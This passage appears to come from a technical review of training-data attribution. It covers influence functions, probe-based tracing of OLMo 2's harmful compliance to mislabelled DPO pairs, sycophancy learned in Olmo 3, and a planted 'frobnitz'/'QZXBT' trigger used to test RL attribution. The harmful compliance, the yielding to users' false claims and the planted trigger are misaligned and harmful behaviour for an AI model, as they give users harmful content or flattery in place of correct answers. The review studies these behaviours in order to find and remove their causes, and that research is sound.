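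Another way to save money is to add the data under study to a finished base model. Tice and colleagues trained one version on only a billion extra tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AIs. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the version trained on such documents throughout pretraining. Adding data late is useful for improving a model, but the result can overstate the effect the same text would have had earlier in training. Among the base models, the documents had a larger effect the later they were added.

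Experiments on small models are affordable, but some behaviour requires skills that small models lack. After its usual SFT, Olmo almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so its good score on that test is weak evidence of how it would act if it did notice. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly because their models couldn't handle long tasks with tools. Even when small models can show a behaviour, the size of an effect may change with model size, and not always in the same direction. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size, whereas OpenAI found that the effect of its documents mostly faded in a larger model with more post-training.

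## Tracing behaviour to training examples

Each ablated training run tests one change, so a developer with millions of training examples needs a way to choose which changes to test. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, meaning how the behaviour would change if the developer removed the example or gave it more weight. They usually do this without retraining the model.

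The direct way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without it, but testing 378,000 examples this way would take 378,000 training runs. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, notes that leaving out subsets of the data instead requires fewer runs, but still hundreds.

### The influence of one example

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, an older tool from statistics, to estimate the answer without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on example $z$. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and find the best weights again:

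$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right]$$

The influence of $z$ on a behaviour $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero:

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is a list with one number per model weight, showing how the loss on $z$ would change if that weight increased slightly. The gradient $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ is the same kind of list for the behaviour. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The transpose, $\top$, turns the list it is attached to into a row so that the product is a single number. Removing $z$ lowers its weight in the average loss from $1/n$ to zero, so the predicted change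 in behaviour is $-I(z, f)/n$.

For example, a toy model could have a single weight $\theta$, the number of emojis in every answer. Its training data are four answers with 2, 4, 4 and 10 emojis. If the loss on an answer with $y$ emojis is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, the best weight is the average number of emojis, 5. The behaviour is the number of emojis, so $\nabla f = 1$, and the curvature $H$ is also 1. For the answer with 10 emojis, the gradient of the loss is $5 - 10 = -5$, which gives an influence of 5. Removing that answer should therefore change the number of emojis by $-5/4$, from 5 to 3.75.

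Retraining on the other three answers actually gives 3.33. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and dropping one of four answers removes a quarter of the data. With 1,000 answers that average 5 emojis, removing one with 10 would lower the average by 0.005005, close to the formula's 0.005.

### What has to be approximated

A chatbot fits the formula's assumptions much less well. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store or invert it. Some methods therefore treat each layer as if it were independent of the others, some compress the gradients, and others leave out the Hessian altogether.

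The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss has a more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The formula also does not account for the order of the examples, although developers train a chatbot on pretraining data before preference pairs.

Gradient-based tracing methods can't directly use a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an answer contains "goblin", because it has no gradient. Researchers therefore usually choose an answer that shows the behaviour and use the log probability that the model assigns to it. If that answer is also unusually long or cheerful, some of the training examples the method identifies will be linked to its length or cheerfulness.

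### Gradients, trajectories and activations

Attribution methods differ in what they compare and what records they need.

| Kind of method | What it compares | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-based | How an example and the behaviour would each push the weights | The training data and one or more checkpoints |
| Trajectory-based | An update's effect after it has passed through later updates | The data and a record of the training run |
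| Activation-based | The model's internal activity on an example and during the behaviour | The data and a checkpoint |

Influence functions and LESS are both gradient-based. LESS compresses the gradients and compares their directions at several checkpoints. TracIn, a simple trajectory-based method, adds up such comparisons over the course of training. Fuller trajectory-based methods also calculate how later updates shrink or amplify the effect of an earlier one. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines errors in these calculations and corrects the largest kind with a version designed for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. Another kind of error depends on the learning rate and the length of the training run.

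Activation-based methods search for training examples that produce activations similar to those the model produces during the behaviour. They don't estimate the effect of removing an example, so researchers need a separate test to determine whether those examples caused the behaviour.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used an activation-based method and then tested its results by retraining. They studied the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. When a user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, this model complies with some harmful requests that it would otherwise usually refuse.

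To measure this, they took 120 such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations, and sampled 100 answers to each. They used GPT-5-mini to classify the answers as harmful or not, and a person agreed with its classification on 90.6% of 500 answers. The SFT checkpoint almost never complied, but the DPO checkpoint complied about 7% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate after DPO was about 25%.

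Comparing the checkpoints had therefore traced the behaviour to DPO before any attribution began, but that still left 378,341 preference pairs to search. The Allen Institute had made these pairs by collecting answers from a pool of 20 language models and using GPT-4o to grade them. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with the highest grade, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the rest.

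### Matching the behaviour to preference pairs

As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Xiao and Aranguri averaged these over all the tokens in an answer, which gives $\bar a(p, r)$ for an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$. They then calculated two differences:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{SFT}})$$

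$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

The behaviour vector is the difference between the DPO checkpoint's harmful answer and the SFT checkpoint's refusal. The vector for training pair $d$ is the difference between its better answer $r_d^{+}$ and its worse one $r_d^{-}$. The SFT checkpoint reads all four answers, so the numbers are comparable. Because DPO favours the better answer, a pair whose vector points the same way as the behaviour vector probably encouraged the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how well the directions match:

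$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the behaviour vector were (3, 4). A pair with the vector (6, 8) would score 1, because the two vectors point in the same direction. A pair with the vector (4, −3) would score 0, because that vector is at a right angle to the behaviour vector, and a pair with (−3, −4) would score −1, because that vector points in the opposite direction. The real scores ranged from about 0.59 to −0.63.

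A behaviour vector from a single prompt would be noisy, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged the vectors from 150 prompts into what they call a probe. They selected these prompts from 8,000 harmful requests they had generated, keeping those for which only the DPO checkpoint gave any harmful answers, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. To check the probe, they added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% when the prompt included a formatting instruction and hardly at all when it didn't, so the probe had captured something more specific than a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

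The highest-scoring pairs looked mislabelled. Their prompts asked for offensive or explicit content, often with detailed instructions about style, and the answer that complied was marked as better than the one that refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the refusal was the better answer.

### Retraining without the suspect pairs

A high score suggests that a pair contributed to the behaviour but doesn't prove it. To test this, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs or swapped their labels, so that the answer marked worse was now marked better, and then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They did the same with pairs chosen by LESS, pairs chosen by a language model that compared the toxicity of the two answers, and pairs chosen at random.

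| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after removing them | Harmful answers after swapping labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| LESS (gradients) | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Probe | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Compared with the 7.63% from DPO on the unchanged data, removing the pairs the probe chose cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. Removing as many random pairs had little effect, which is strong evidence that the probe's pairs were an important cause. Removing the probe's pairs also left the model's scores for maths and following instructions about the same, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

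Correcting the mislabelled pairs probably accounts for only part of the 78% reduction in harmful answers, since swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 35%. The random swaps may have had this effect because so many wrong labels weaken everything the model learns in DPO. The maths score fell from 72.5% to about 68% after either kind of swap, which fits that explanation.

The differences between the ranking methods are less certain because the published intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, depending on the number removed, so a gap of less than one point between the probe and the toxicity judge could be chance. The order of the methods also changed with the number of pairs removed. With only 3,000 removed, LESS and the toxicity judge both did better than the probe.

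Xiao and Aranguri also checked which of the 20 models had written the suspect answers. For each model, they measured the share of its better answers that appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then removed every pair that included an answer from any of the four models with the largest shares. This worked best when they scored the pairs with a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the best match. With that variant, removing the pairs cut harmful answers by nearly 85%, to 1.17%.

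Dropping the four models is an impressive remedy, but it explains the behaviour less precisely. The four had written the better answer in 92,622 pairs, so dropping them removed at least a quarter of the data, most of it unrelated to harmful requests. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, and dropping any of these sets helped a lot. Dropping four models at random would have shown how much of the improvement depends on which models are dropped, but the study doesn't report such a run.

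In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a post about the study, Aranguri's employer Goodfire puts the cost of ranking all the pairs at about $30 for the probe, $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity judge. These figures exclude the retraining and the search for the 150 prompts, which required generating 3.2 million answers from the two checkpoints and scoring each for toxicity. The probe and LESS both used those prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them, so the judge may not be the most expensive option for a single investigation.

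### Looking for changes that nobody expected

The same vectors can help find unexpected habits. Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts and random training pairs, scored every combination, and grouped prompts that matched similar pairs. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to use more bold type, and a count confirmed that bold markers had risen from 1.1 to 6.1 per answer. Another showed longer replies to greetings, and a third showed compliance with harmful requests.

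In Olmo 3, the method identified a group of prompts involving harmful role-play. The share of harmful answers to these prompts rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it.

A person still has to look at each group and decide what its members have in common. The paper credits this method with revealing the formatting behaviour. In the post, however, Goodfire doesn't claim that grouping alone would have found it again, and says the team originally noticed the behaviour in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversation records.

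### How attribution methods compare with simpler ones

Xiao and Aranguri tested one behaviour in one family of models. Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods across three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques sometimes did as well or better. For example, a classifier that rated documents for educational value roughly matched or beat the attribution methods at choosing pretraining data, and it needed much less computation than the gradient-based ones.

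The unsafe examples most closely resemble an unwanted chatbot habit. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 of them into 10,000 ordinary conversations and had each method rank the full set. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe answers to similar harmful requests. The scores below are for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, except those for WildGuard, a separate safety classifier. A perfect ranking scores 1.

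| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe answers to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similar gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often failed to distinguish an unsafe answer from a refusal to the same sort of request, apparently because the two examples looked alike. A developer who deleted the refusals as a result could make the model less safe. Preference pairs make the problem easier because both answers respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. Xiao and Aranguri's method gives a negative score to a pair that favours refusal.

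Attribution did better at tracing facts. Ordinary text search does well on older tests of this kind because the source and the model's answer share many words. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the source documents to reduce this overlap. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ranking documents by gradient similarity placed 63% of the sources in the top 50 results, compared with 31% for text search. The more elaborate influence-function methods EKFAC and DataInf couldn't run on a model of that size with the team's set-up.

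### Scoring a whole stage

Zhang and colleagues use a trajectory-based method to estimate the effect of a whole stage, that is, how the final model would differ without the stage's updates. They first estimate the effect of each update, then add up the estimates for all the updates in the stage. If we leave out momentum and weight decay, two features of the training algorithm that the full method includes, the estimate for update $t$ is

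$$\hat\tau_t = \nabla\gamma(x, \theta_K)^\top (I - \eta_{K-1}H_{K-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last bracket is the change that update $t$ made to the weights. Each of the other brackets shows how a later update, with learning rate $\eta_k$ and Hessian $H_k$, shrinks or stretches that change ($I$ stands for no alteration). Finally, $\nabla\gamma$ converts what remains into a change in the behaviour $\gamma$ for prompt $x$. The estimate for a stage $S$ is

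$$\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t \in S} \hat\tau_t$$

With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later update multiplies an earlier change by 0.9, so after 20 updates only 12% of it remains. If the curvature is −1, the multiplier is 1.1 and the change grows to 6.7 times its original size. Errors in the estimate can grow in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how smooth and stable training is, the error is at most

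$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, D_S^2\, L_\gamma \exp(2 \eta \Lambda R)$$

Here $D_S$ is the total size of the stage's updates, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, and $R$ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. $L_\gamma$ depends on how sharply the loss and the behaviour curve. The method calculates everything along the path that training actually took. Without an early stage, the model would have taken a different path, and the two paths have more time to separate when many updates follow. If $2\eta\Lambda$ were 0.001, the exponential part would be 2.7 with 1,000 updates left and about 22,000 with 10,000 left.

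The guarantee is weakest for pretraining because that stage comes first and makes the largest total change. However, the guarantee only sets an upper limit on the error, and the real error may be much smaller.

Zhang and colleagues measured the real error by training classifiers in three stages, each with different data, and then retraining them with one stage skipped. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples.

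| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic online comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The earliest stage has the lowest correlation on the first two tasks, as the error limit would suggest, but the last stage has the lowest on the X-rays. The estimates can also be the wrong size even when the correlation is high. If the true effects on three test examples were 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates were 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be perfect. An investigator who wants to know whether SFT or RL contributed more needs estimates of the right size for both stages.

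These models were all small, and included image classifiers, a Gemma 3 language model with an added classification layer, and Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million weights. In the Pythia tests, the researchers trained only small additions of up to 788,000 weights, and the stage they estimated lasted 20 updates. None of the tests involved a chatbot writing free text. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether the method works on large models.

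### Behaviour with many interchangeable causes

OLMo 2's behaviour was relatively easy to trace because a limited number of mislabelled pairs taught it directly. Blank and colleagues tried the same probe method on Olmo 3, whose tendency to abandon correct answers rises from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs, nearly a quarter of the data, barely reduced this tendency.

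The training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour to remove. Only 4% of the answer pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both answers did what the user asked. Overall, the answers marked as better didn't agree with users more often than those marked as worse. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was usually the one marked as worse.

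Swapping the labels on the pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B showed that these pairs could teach the behaviour. With the original labels, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, so that the smaller model's answers were marked as better, it gave in 0.6% of the time, well below the SFT checkpoint's 12%. Apparently, each pair reflected the difference between the two models that wrote it only slightly, but thousands of pairs together had a large effect.

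Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen set were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could remove more than 70% of the DPO data without reducing the behaviour. This is a problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. Suppose giving in rises by 20 points over the first 75,000 pairs and then levels off. Removing any one of the 260,000 pairs would change nothing, so each pair's influence would be zero, and so would their sum, even though removing all the pairs would eliminate the full 20-point rise. Adding up the effects of a stage's updates, as Zhang and colleagues do, could fail in the same way.

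In such cases, tracing behaviour to a source of data makes more sense than tracing it to single examples. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model with different pairs of teachers. The ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the new models gave in. Replacing the answers was informative but deleting examples was not, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini.

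### Rollouts that change as the model learns

RL trains the model on its own rollouts, so removing one from training also changes later rollouts. If a high score for one answer about goblins raises the share of answers that mention them from 1% to 1.1%, the next round will contain about 10% more such answers for the reward to reinforce.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, include this feedback by defining a rollout's influence as how the final model would differ if training had skipped that rollout and the model had then generated all its later data afresh. Their formula accounts for two effects. Skipping the rollout changes the weights, and later updates shrink or amplify that change, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. The changed weights also alter which rollouts the model produces. An earlier method by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) covered only a single round of RL, which can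 be misleading. In a simulated moon landing, some actions looked harmful over one round but improved the final model.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining simulated robots with parts of the data removed. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on the other. The correlations were 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, and slightly below zero for random scores. Correlations of about 0.2 are an improvement on TracIn, but are too low to identify the cause of a habit with any confidence.

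Ignoring the effect on later rollouts made almost no difference to these results, and the simpler calculation takes much less computation. But the test covered only two rounds of training, and a feedback loop like the one in the goblin example needs many rounds to build up. The theoretical argument for ignoring the effect also assumes a learning rate that keeps falling. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the rollouts may matter more in other settings.

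Rough estimates of influence can still help improve training. Liu and colleagues used their estimates to discard harmful rollouts while training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with standard training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also filters rollouts by estimated influence when training language models with RL. Filtering can help on average even if many individual rollouts are misjudged, but investigating the cause of a behaviour requires accurate estimates for particular rollouts.

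### A test with a known cause

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a habit planted during RL. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A short round of SFT introduced the link, and RL then gave a large bonus to some early rollouts containing "QZXBT". In a similar set-up, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that received the bonus and retrained the model. The habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

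Several attribution methods mostly identified the training steps in which the model learned something, rather than the rollouts that taught it the habit. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit, did about as well, because groups of rollouts with equal scores produce no update and the bonus made the scores unequal.

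Nautiyal then scored rollouts separately and measured how often a method ranked one with "QZXBT" above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. After Nautiyal corrected for the probability the model assigned to each answer, the results for three training runs were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. The second model's result fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Nautiyal sampled new answers from it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the method worked or that it didn't, depending on the test.

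The experiment used one small model and one artificial habit, and Nautiyal had to score newly generated rollouts because the training logs didn't include the text of the original ones. In all three runs, the gradient for the tokens of "QZXBT" alone matched the habit, but the gradient for the whole answer didn't reliably match it. Scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts may therefore work better for habits like the goblins, which take up a few tokens in a long answer. It is less likely to help with flattery, which can run through an entire answer.

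### Rewards and missing records

Even perfect attribution scores for every rollout wouldn't identify a faulty reward. Suppose four rollouts for the same prompt each score 0.5, and a reward for playfulness adds 0.2 to the one that mentions a goblin. The average becomes 0.55, so the goblin rollout gets an advantage of +0.15 and the others get −0.05. Without the playfulness reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from these rollouts. An attribution method might pick out the goblin rollout, but the developer would still need to find out why it scored well. Deleting that rollout wouldn't help much, because the same reward would favour the next one that mentions a goblin.

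A developer who has stored the separate reward scores can recalculate the advantages without one reward and see which updates would have been different. This gives a good indication of where that reward mattered, but it doesn't account for the different rollouts the model would have written after those updates. Retraining without the reward avoids this problem.

The probe found pairs in OLMo 2's preference data that favoured harmful answers, and those labels came from GPT-4o's grades. Attribution traced the behaviour to these pairs, but explaining why they favoured harmful answers would require investigating the grading.

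All these methods also need records that outsiders rarely have. Xiao and Aranguri needed the preference data, the checkpoint before DPO and the training code, and they describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive open model family that provides them. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs the gradients and the internal state of the training algorithm from throughout training. Saving these made training take three to six times as long for their image classifiers, but only 10% to 20% longer for the small additions to Pythia. A company that doesn't save such records during training may have to reconstruct them from a few checkpoints, which makes the estimates less accurate.
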